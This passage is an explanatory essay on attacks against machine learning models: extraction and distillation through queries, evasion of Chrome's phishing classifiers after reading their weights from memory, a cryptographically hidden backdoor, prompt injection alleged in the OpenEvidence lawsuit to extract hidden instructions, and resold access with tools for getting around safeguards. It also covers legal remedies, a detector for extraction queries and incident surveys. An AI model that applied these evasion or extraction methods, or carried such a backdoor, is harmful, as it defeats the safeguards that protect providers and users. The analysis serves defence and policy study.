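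This is usually true, but the thief may lack realistic inputs or need millions of queries, and the copy may miss rare cases.

A model can also hide behaviour that an attacker can't learn from ordinary queries. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. A thief could therefore copy the model's useful abilities through queries without discovering the backdoor.

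### Models shipped inside apps

When a model runs on a user's phone or computer, the distinction between stealing and probing matters much less. The user already has the parameter file, though perhaps in a disguised form, and can watch the program use it.

Google's Chrome browser contained a model of this kind for spotting phishing pages. It was a logistic regression that combined the weights of 2,130 scoring rules into a score between 0 and 1. If the score reached 0.5, Chrome sent the page's address to Google for a further check. Chrome had more than a billion users at the time of the study.

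*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers recovered Chrome's phishing model. Most of Chrome's source code is public, in a project called Chromium, but the browser gets the model separately from Google's servers. The researchers used the public code to find where the browser calculates the phishing score, then read all the model's weights from the computer's memory while the browser was running.

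Google had disguised the features that the rules look for, such as particular words on a page, by storing only their hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that is easy to calculate from a word but infeasible to reverse. Hashing protects a random 128-bit string well, but an attacker can identify an ordinary word by hashing every word in a large collection and looking for matches. This method identified 815 of the 1,009 features within about a dozen hours.

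| Scoring rules | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recovered | 1,807 | 84.8% |
| Partly recovered | 196 | 9.2% |
| Not recovered | 127 | 6.0% |

The recovered rules included most of those with large weights. The researchers then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 scored too low for Chrome to report them. The attack worked without the missing 6% of rules, though they would have mattered to someone who wanted a complete and readable copy.

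Google later added a neural network that examines a small screenshot of each page. Miao, Feng and colleagues read this model from memory too (*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, 2023). It took up only 3.05 megabytes. Its format, designed for devices with little computing power, did not support calculating gradients, so the researchers rebuilt the model in one that did. They collected 135 real phishing pages the network had detected and altered them slightly. The network then missed all 135.

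Mobile apps often protect their models less than Google did. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) review attacks on models stored on devices, and describe a 2019 study that extracted 211 models from 16,500 Android apps. Only 39.2% of the models were obfuscated (made deliberately hard to read), and 19.2% were encrypted. A later study of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of models had no protection, depending on the store. More than 80 apps used the same model, so an attacker who found an error in one app could probably exploit it in the others.

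Encryption protects a model only partly, because the app normally has to decrypt the model in memory before using it. A developer can run the model in a secure part of the processor that other software cannot read. But when Nayan and colleagues tried published attacks and defences on real models, some didn't perform as well as their creators had reported, and some used a lot of computing power and battery. Many had no public code.

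These figures don't show how many of the models were worth stealing. Developers may leave a model unprotected because they downloaded it for free, which could also explain why 80 apps used the same model.

### Traces, copies and repairs

The table compares the two targets, with theft and probing listed separately. It assumes that the model runs on its owner's servers.

| | Stealing source code | Stealing parameters | Probing software | Probing a model |
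|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Readable program, sometimes passwords | Working model | Rules, flaws or keys | Similar behaviour, some parameters or training text |
| Access needed | Code repository or an insider | Model's server or an insider | Ability to send inputs and see replies | Ability to send queries and see answers |
| Traces | Logins and downloads | Logins and often a very large transfer | Unusual requests and errors | Query and payment records |
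| Completeness | Exact for the files taken | Exact | Usually partial | Usually approximate, exact for some small models |
| Repair | Correct flaws, change passwords | None for the stolen copy | Correct the faulty lines | Retrain, or reveal less in answers |

Traces of an attack are useful only if someone examines them. Microsoft could reconstruct which files the SolarWinds hackers had opened and what they had searched for, but it did not detect them until December 2020, after they had begun viewing files in late November. A provider has complete records of the queries sent to its model, but each query may look like normal use, as in the distillation campaigns. When a model runs on the attacker's phone, the model's developer may have no record of the attack.

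Fixing flaws in stolen source code can make the stolen copy less valuable. After F5 disclosed the theft of its code, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave providers a week to install F5's latest patches. Once a customer installs a patch, an attacker who finds the corrected flaw in the stolen code can no longer exploit it on that customer's systems. Programmers can often fix such a flaw by changing a few lines, then test that the rest of the program still works.

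When a model gives a wrong answer, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the owner has to retrain the model or add another check around it. Neither fix stops a thief from selling or using a stolen copy.

Models can also be easier to fix than source code. A code patch protects customers only after they install it, while the owner of a model on a central server can replace it for everyone at once. Google can also automatically update the models that Chrome runs on users' devices. Miao and colleagues found that simple changes to the screenshot model made it detect most of their altered pages again. Yet the evasion method that Liang and colleagues published in 2016 still worked against Chrome's older phishing model seven years later.

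## What counts as a breach when every query is permitted

Engineers and lawyers mean different things by "breach". To a security engineer, it means getting past a technical barrier. To a lawyer, breaking a promise in a contract is also a breach. A company that trains a rival model on answers it paid for may therefore commit a breach of contract without any breach of security. Palo Alto Networks' phrase "no breach required" blurs four situations:

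- technical intrusion, in which somebody gets past a barrier such as a login
- access under a false identity, in which the provider admits somebody who lied about who they are
- use against the terms of service, in which a customer acts under their own name but does something they agreed not to do
- unwelcome but permitted use, which the owner dislikes but has not forbidden

The competitor who worked out the courier's prices from three quotes belongs in the last group, unless the website's terms forbid it. Other cases are more serious.

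| Case | Gets past a technical barrier? | False identity? | Against the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paying customer trains a rival model on the answers | No | No | Usually |
| A researcher measures a model's hidden width | No | No | Depends on the terms |
| A company uses thousands of fraudulent accounts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody logs in with a stolen password | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first three cases, nobody breaks into the provider's infrastructure. The server answers the attacker as it would any customer, and the attacker cannot access the parameters, the source code or other customers' data.

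A paying customer's breach of contract may not involve the provider's computers. The contract allows the customer to buy thousands of bug repairs but not to train a competing model on them, and that training happens on the customer's own chips, perhaps months later. Whether a researcher breaches the terms depends on permission. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's consent to measure its models, but somebody who sent the same queries without consent might break a term against reverse engineering.

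Calling the queries in the third case "permitted" is misleading. Anthropic restricts access to Claude by country, and the companies it accused used fraudulent accounts to get around the restriction. The accounts had permission to send queries, but the people behind them would have been refused if they had told the truth.

The harm from a stolen password depends on whose it is. A customer's password lets an intruder read that customer's conversations, but it gives the intruder no more access to the model than the customer has. An engineer's password might let the intruder reach the model's parameter file.

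### When access becomes a computer crime

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the authorisation they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. For years, prosecutors argued that people exceeded their authorisation if they used a computer for a forbidden purpose.

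The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, though police rules allowed searches only for police work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorisation, because he was entitled to search that database. Under the ruling, a person exceeds their authorisation only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The majority worried that the government's reading would make millions of ordinary people criminals, such as employees who read the news on a work computer.

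By this reasoning, a customer who distils a model under their own name probably doesn't break the Act, because they are allowed to query the model and a bad purpose doesn't change that. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers can put data off limits or whether a contract can too.

Fraudulent accounts are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the Act may fit them better than trade-secret law does, because the companies used false credentials to get around access restrictions. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supports this view. A federal appeals court held in that case that a company had lost its authorisation once Facebook told it in writing to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to let it into their accounts. A company that returns under new names after a provider has banned it is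 in a similar position. But prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial.

### When a model's answers give away a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue somebody who acquired it by "improper means". The owner must show that the information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering or working something out independently.

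The courier's competitor is therefore safe, and so is someone who buys a machine and takes it apart. Someone who opens an account under a false name and then reverse engineers a model has done one thing the Act forbids and one it permits, and the Act has no rule about which counts for more.

Even honest-looking queries can be improper if there are enough of them, as *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) shows. Compulife's website gave anyone a free life-insurance quote, calculated from a secret database. Competitors hired a hacker whose program requested quotes for every combination of personal details in two postal areas and collected more than 43 million. The trial judge saw no misappropriation because each quote was public. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court disagreed, reasoning that Compulife had invited the public to look up as many quotes as a person could, but a program could collect far more,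 and taking enough of them might amount to taking the database. It sent the case back, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret.

Collecting 13 million answers from a language model is less like taking 43 million quotes from Compulife's database than an AI company could argue. The quotes reproduced part of an existing database, whereas a language model has no stored table of answers to take. Compulife's website was also meant for people, so automated collection went beyond what it had offered. An AI company's API is meant for programs, and the company charges for every answer they collect. The argument would be stronger for a small model whose parameters an attacker could calculate exactly, because the attacker would then have the secret itself.

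The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar exception. It allows people to observe, study or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess if they have no valid legal duty to refrain. Under the preamble, the parties may agree to rule out reverse engineering, although national law can restrict such agreements. A term against reverse engineering may therefore matter more in Europe than in the United States, where breaking it doesn't automatically make the method improper. The Directive also prohibits conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which could well cover fraudulent accounts. It is less certain whether a model that customers can query but never possess counts as a product.

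Queries can also weaken the owner's claim to a trade secret. Protection is in danger when the information becomes generally known, or when any competent competitor could extract it cheaply by lawful means. If one competitor extracts a model and keeps it secret, the model may still be unknown to everyone else. CMS, an international law firm, therefore goes too far in arguing that protection is lost once outsiders can reconstruct a model from its answers. It recommends patents as one alternative.

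### OpenEvidence and the hidden instructions

A lawsuit in Massachusetts might have settled some of these questions. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical. It accused Pathway of using dozens of prompt-injection attacks to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The claims included theft of trade secrets, computer fraud and breach of contract.

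OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway had stolen credentials. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), Pathway allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a restriction on non-medical use. If so, the case resembles the fraudulent accounts more than the stolen password, because the credentials were used as proof of profession rather than to log in to an existing customer's account.

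According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied in June 2025 that it had accessed only public information and that prompting a public chatbot was lawful reverse engineering. In a later motion, Pathway Medical (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret, that the computer-fraud law does not apply to public websites, and that the terms-of-use claim failed.

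OpenEvidence was in an awkward position because it called the instructions the "crown jewels" of its product in a related complaint, while also complaining that users could get the product to reveal them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details that users can freely get from a model can still be a trade secret. The false identity might have helped OpenEvidence, since information that people can get only by lying is not readily available by proper means.

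No court decided the Pathway case. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A week after dropping the Pathway suit, OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) concludes that the Pathway case raised the main issues and left them unanswered. It is also unclear whether the attempts to obtain the instructions succeeded.

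### Is contract law enough?

One view is that these disputes belong in contract law. The provider writes the terms, the customer accepts them, and a court can order a customer who breaks them to stop or to pay for the harm. The court doesn't have to decide whether a model's answer is a trade secret or whether a login counts as an access barrier. Researchers and ordinary users who break a minor term risk losing their accounts rather than being prosecuted, and the Supreme Court was concerned about such prosecutions in *Van Buren*. People also remain free to study a product unless they have agreed not to.

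LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs supports this view, because contract law worked where computer-fraud law had not. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of it. In 2022 an appeals court thought computer-fraud law probably didn't apply to pages that anyone could open. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and an order to stop.

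The opposing view is that contracts do little against a company that is hard to find and even harder to sue. Just Security describes the expected cost of distillation as close to zero. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. A provider may not know who was behind an account, and an American judgment is difficult to enforce in China. Damages are also hard to calculate, because the provider would have to show how much of the rival model came from its own model's answers. The breach of contract claim itself can also fail. In 2024 a judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that collects public posts, partly because they conflicted with copyright law.

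The penalty may also be too small to deter copying. Suppose that copying saves a company $50 million, and that the provider has a 5% chance of identifying the company, winning in court and collecting the money. The expected penalty would match the saving only if the court awarded $1 billion. Such a large award is very unlikely, because contract damages are meant to compensate for a loss and American courts rarely add punitive damages. If the chance of success were 80%, as it might be against a well-known American competitor, an award of $62.5 million would be enough.

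Contract law therefore works much better against the paying customer in the first case than against the companies behind thousands of fraudulent accounts. Trade-secret claims can bring larger damages, which is one reason companies try them despite the poor fit. Just Security favors export controls and sanctions, which the government can impose without taking anyone to court.

### Bills before Congress

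Several bills would make distillation more costly for foreign companies, but none appears to have become law by mid-November 2026.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act has attracted the most attention. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would require the government to assess model extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $35 million up to 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed attaching it to a larger bill. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

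Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced the BLADE Act in August. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that it would also create a public list and require the Commerce and Treasury departments to impose export controls and financial sanctions on the companies named.

A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it would impose no penalties. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on.

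The definition is also the main point of dispute over the House bill. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants changes that would protect legitimate research. A Taiwanese report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), explains the objection in more detail. The bill relies heavily on whether somebody violated the terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could widen the scope of federal sanctions by editing its terms. Critics want the law to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition would cover the fraudulent accounts but leave the paying customer and the researcher to contract law, which seems sensible.

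The government could act without a new law by adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. By mid-October it had not done so over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China recommended in November that the United States "impose costs on illicit extraction".

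### Looking for a pattern in the queries

Extracting a model through queries leaves no unfamiliar login or large transfer for the owner to notice. A request to fix a bug looks the same whether the customer wants a working program or a training example, so the owner has to look for evidence across many queries.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, describe one way to look for it. Their detector collects 1,500 queries, which may come from one customer or several, and compares them with past queries that the provider believes were honest. An existing language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, arranged so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates

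score = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 × S(new, past)

where S is the average similarity between pairs of queries, from 0 for unrelated queries to 1 for identical ones. Statisticians call this measure maximum mean discrepancy. If the new queries are as varied as the past ones and cover the same subjects, all three averages might be 0.40, and the score is 0. If the new queries resemble one another more closely (0.60) and the past ones less (0.35), the score is 0.60 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.30.

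The detector compares batches of queries from honest users with one another and sets the limit for a suspicious score so that 95% of those comparisons fall below it. It needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider seldom knows what the next attack's queries will be about.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of honest queries with queries from published extraction methods. It flagged every batch that consisted entirely of extraction queries and only 0.3% of honest batches, or about six in 2,100. That is lower than the 5% the limit might suggest, probably because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 comparisons, which removes most of the chance variation. The honest batches came from a small number of public datasets, so many of them may have shared queries.

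The detector is less reliable when extraction makes up only a small part of the traffic. It also needs a clean sample of honest queries, and a company that has been a target for months without knowing it may not have one. When 5% of the supposedly honest sample came from attackers, the detector flagged 63% of the honest batches. Honest customers' interests also change, so the provider has to keep updating the sample. Liu and colleagues ran all their tests offline, using only the text of the queries. A real provider could also consider when the queries arrived and how the customer paid.

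A more basic limitation is that 0.3% is a rate per batch, not per customer. An honest customer who sends 1,500 queries a day produces 30 batches a month. If false alarms occurred at random, about 8.6% of such customers would trigger at least one a month, but they probably don't occur at random. In the tests, each honest batch was a random sample from the same dataset as the past queries, whereas a real customer's queries are not a random sample of all customers' queries. A law firm that asks only about leases would look very different from a provider's average traffic and might set off the alarm every day.

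### Why most flagged customers may be honest

Few customers are trying to copy a model, so most of those a detector flags may be flagged wrongly. The membership tests in the hospital example have the same problem. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are collecting answers to train a rival model. If its detector flags 90 of those 100 and 1% of the honest customers, it flags 999 honest customers along with the 90 copiers.

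| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged customers, about 8%, are copying the model. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would lose 11 honest customers for each copier it caught. If the false-alarm rate were 0.3% per customer, 23% of flagged customers would be copiers, so most would still be honest.

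A second check helps a lot if it relies on different evidence, such as whether many accounts share a payment method. If it also catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, independently of the first, applying it to the 1,089 customers already flagged would leave 81 copiers and about ten honest customers. The two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 copiers. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a university whose students all work on the same assignment might be flagged by both.

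How certain the provider must be depends on what it does next. Asking a flagged customer to confirm their identity causes a few minutes' annoyance, while closing the account could stop a small company's product from working. Being publicly listed as a model thief and then sanctioned could ruin a company. Critics cited by 何 worry that the House bill would let the government rely on AI companies' own disclosures for such a list. They want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for every accusation.

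## Which of the three reasons the record of attacks supports

The claim that attackers target models because the models hold valuable things or make decisions worth influencing is a claim about motives. Researchers can show that an attack is possible by carrying it out, but this doesn't show that anyone else wants to. Better evidence of motive is what attackers admit, which targets they choose, and what they do with the result.

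Someone who sends 50,000 photographs to the website that names garden birds might be copying the model, writing a thesis or testing how much traffic the site can take. If a rival app appears two months later and misnames the same birds, copying becomes by far the most likely explanation. The choice of target can reveal just as much about the motive. MiniMax's alleged switch to Anthropic's newest model makes sense for a company collecting training data, but a vandal would have had little reason to make it. Admissions are less reliable than they seem, because people who get caught have a reason to give an innocent explanation.

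### What practitioners report

Early surveys recorded what organisations feared more than what attackers had done. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity, and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice.) Tay, which one financial technology company mentioned, may partly explain the fear of poisoning. A security analyst whose main problems were targeted phishing and malware said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

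In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as crypto-mining, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

Even 3.6% is a high estimate, because two of the five described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anybody had caused them deliberately. A third described job seekers spamming a system to improve their chances, and a fourth gave few details. The fifth described workers at a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of Palo Alto Networks' three reasons covers people protecting their jobs.

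Another respondent had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then share the results to help others get past them. This is only one anecdote, but it shows real users probing a model through ordinary use to influence its decisions.

Outsiders cannot query many models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners. About 48% said that outsiders could not query their model, and 40% said that they could. The survey recruited people through social media and professional groups, so the sample wasn't random. The share of models open to queries is probably higher now, because companies have released many chatbots since the survey ended in mid-2023.

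More recent surveys report more attacks, but they count different things. Gartner (2025), a market research company, surveyed security leaders. Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, published the *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025). IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) and *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) present results from an annual study of organisations that have suffered data breaches.

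| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 security leaders | Attack on an AI application through its prompt | 32% |
| Gartner, 2025 | The same | Attack on the infrastructure of a generative AI application | 29% |
| Lakera, 2025 | Survey respondents | Security incident related to generative AI | 15% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 breached organisations | Breach of AI models or applications | 13% |
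| IBM, 2026 | 602 breached organisations | The same | Over 20% |

The 32% depends heavily on what a respondent calls an attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses an international standard that defines an attack as any attempt to steal, alter or damage an asset or to use it without authorisation. Under that definition, a customer who tries to make a shop's chatbot swear for fun could count as an attacker. Lakera's "incidents" include biased outputs, which don't require an attacker.

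IBM's definition is stricter, but its percentages apply only to organisations that had already suffered a breach. If a quarter of all organisations had a breach in a given year, IBM's 20% would be 5% of all organisations. The most common causes in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), which are weaknesses in the systems around the model. Some attackers apparently did use the model's answers, because IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) ranks model inversion as the costliest kind of incident, at $6.07 million on average, though that average doesn't show how many such incidents there were.

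Two of the most striking figures in these surveys do not measure attacks on models. Gartner found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack, in which AI-generated material is used to deceive people or automated processes. IBM's "one in four" counts breaches in which the attackers used AI.

None of these percentages tells us what the attackers wanted.

### Sorting the incident collections

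The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. It held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but most were not attacks on models. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 of the database's incidents and reports that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) links 320 incidents to 47 AI companies and reports that most public incidents concerned harmful content, whereas companies and academics concentrated on technical weaknesses.

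MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a collection that focuses on attacks. EC-Council, a training company, counts 57 "real-world" case studies in it. That label is misleading because MITRE (2024) describes new entries as based on either real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to test its security.

Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early version of MITRE's collection, lists 11 cases. In the count below, a case counts as research if the people behind it were testing a system, demonstrating a weakness or reporting one, with or without the owner's permission. All other cases count as real attacks, including those by unknown people.

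Eight of the 11 attacks were research. Microsoft's staff attacked two of the company's own systems, and MITRE's staff attacked a face-recognition system. Outside researchers evaded Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, copied translation services, reproduced GPT-2, and found a badly configured code repository at Clearview AI. The Clearview case is debatable because the researcher did get into the repository, but they reported the problem.

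This leaves three real attacks. The proportion can't be generalised, because the list is old and Hack Liberty shows that MITRE selected the cases to cover a range of attackers and methods. The table adds four later attacks from ATLAS with well-documented methods, so it illustrates motives but doesn't measure how common they are.

| Attack | Access used | Likely purpose | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
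| Tay, 2016 | Ordinary messages | Mischief or harassment | What users made it post |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Ordinary file uploads | Unknown | None |
| Chinese tax face check, from 2018 | Bought photographs, altered phones | Money | False tax invoices |
| ID.me, 2020–2021 | Applications with forged documents | Money | Benefits collected |
| PyTorch, 2022 | Software supply chain | Disputed | Stolen files, a claim of research |
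| ShadowRay, from 2023 | Exposed servers | Computing power and passwords | Cryptocurrency mining |
| LLMjacking, 2024 | Stolen cloud credentials | Use of models at others' expense | Software for reselling access |

The tax and ID.me cases are the clearest evidence that people attack models to influence decisions. In China, fraudsters turned photographs into moving faces, passed the tax authority's identity check and issued false invoices. MITRE (2023) puts the losses at more than $77 million. ID.me checked the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits in California. One man filed at least 180 false claims, sometimes wearing a wig in his photographs, and received at least $3.4 million. Neither fraud required a copy of the model or gradient calculations, which fits the simple tactics in the phishing case studies.

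None of the seven attackers is known to have wanted a copy of a model. The distillation campaigns are the best evidence that people attack models for their proprietary value, because the choice of questions and the switch to new models are hard to explain otherwise. In the 11 early cases, copying appears only in research. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes how Microsoft's red team used queries to rebuild a model that allocated cloud resources, looked for inputs the copy handled badly, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. The exercise shows that reconnaissance through queries can work, but Microsoft's staff attacked the model as part of their job.

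The attacks on Tay and VirusTotal needed only ordinary inputs, but the attackers used those inputs to carry out the attack rather than to study the model first. The attackers in the PyTorch, ShadowRay and LLMjacking cases used methods that would work against any software. Liaghati (2025), in *MITRE ATLAS*, likewise gave examples of malicious attacks on the systems that host AI rather than on the models.

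Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks on a model. They wrote this in September 2026, but the two studies they cite for it date from 2023 and 2024, before the distillation campaigns became public and before agents were common. One of the studies, by Apruzzese and colleagues, quotes the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not optimising an adversarial example, and that criminals already have cheaper ways past detectors.

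The other study, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), collected 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new research. The researchers found that published reports usually leave out too much about the company and its AI system to allow a thorough study of the attackers' motives.

### Attacks that leave no record

Attacks through queries are probably underrepresented in every collection. Suppose attackers break into 100 companies and copy models at another 100 through queries. If the companies notice half of the break-ins but only 5% of the copying, and disclose one in five of the attacks they notice, the public record will contain ten break-ins and one case of copying, even though the two were equally common.

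Attacks on decisions can be missing from the record even when the victim notices them. If a fraudster keeps a payment just under the bank's limit, the bank records the loss as card fraud. Nobody reports it to a database of AI incidents, although the fraudster evaded a model.

Outsiders who find a weakness may have nowhere to report it. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI in their policies. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that most incident databases rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations affected. Journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a copied fraud model.

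Companies also choose what to disclose. An AI company that wants the government to act against foreign competitors has a reason to publicise their distillation campaigns, and may prefer not to mention a customer who embarrassed it. If Anthropic had identified the wrong company from its private logs, the argument that the accounts' owner was building a rival model would be much weaker.

Other companies profit from alarm about these attacks. In 2020 Gartner, which sells advice on such risks, predicted that by 2022 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The 2022 survey of 139 practitioners found a handful of cases, which is no evidence that the prediction came true. Trend Micro, which sells security software, called its own contribution to ATLAS "both rare and highly impactful", though it describes only how a supply-chain attack could poison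 a model.

### Motives the three reasons leave out

Some attackers want to use a model without paying for it. In LLMjacking, they steal a customer's cloud credentials and send queries at the customer's expense. At $15 per million tokens, 200 million tokens a day would cost the victim $3,000 a day. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, reports that attackers who break into cloud accounts are notably interested in the language models hosted there. The thief gets commercially valuable use of the model, but not the algorithms or training data that Palo Alto Networks lists. The attackers in ShadowRay didn't need a model, since the chips that run AI can also mine cryptocurrency.

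Stolen access can also hide who is asking for forbidden material. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing customers' access keys to its AI service and selling the access, along with tools for getting around the safeguards. Buyers used the service to get harmful images that the provider would have refused them, including sexual images of celebrities.

Other people attack models out of curiosity, for amusement or to harass someone, and these motives are hard to tell apart. The users who made Tay abusive earned nothing from it, but their messages alone don't show whether they hated the people Tay insulted or enjoyed embarrassing Microsoft.

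Researchers also attack models, since a successful attack can lead to a publication, a job or a reward. Bieringer and colleagues count more than 2,300 reports on Huntr, which pays people for finding flaws in AI software, far more than there are cases in ATLAS. Most of these researchers presumably want the owner to fix the flaw, but a claim of research can also serve as an excuse. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package that installed automatically for some users of a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The package copied files from their computers, including private keys used to log in to other machines. A person claiming responsibility apologised and said that it had been ethical research and that the data had been deleted.
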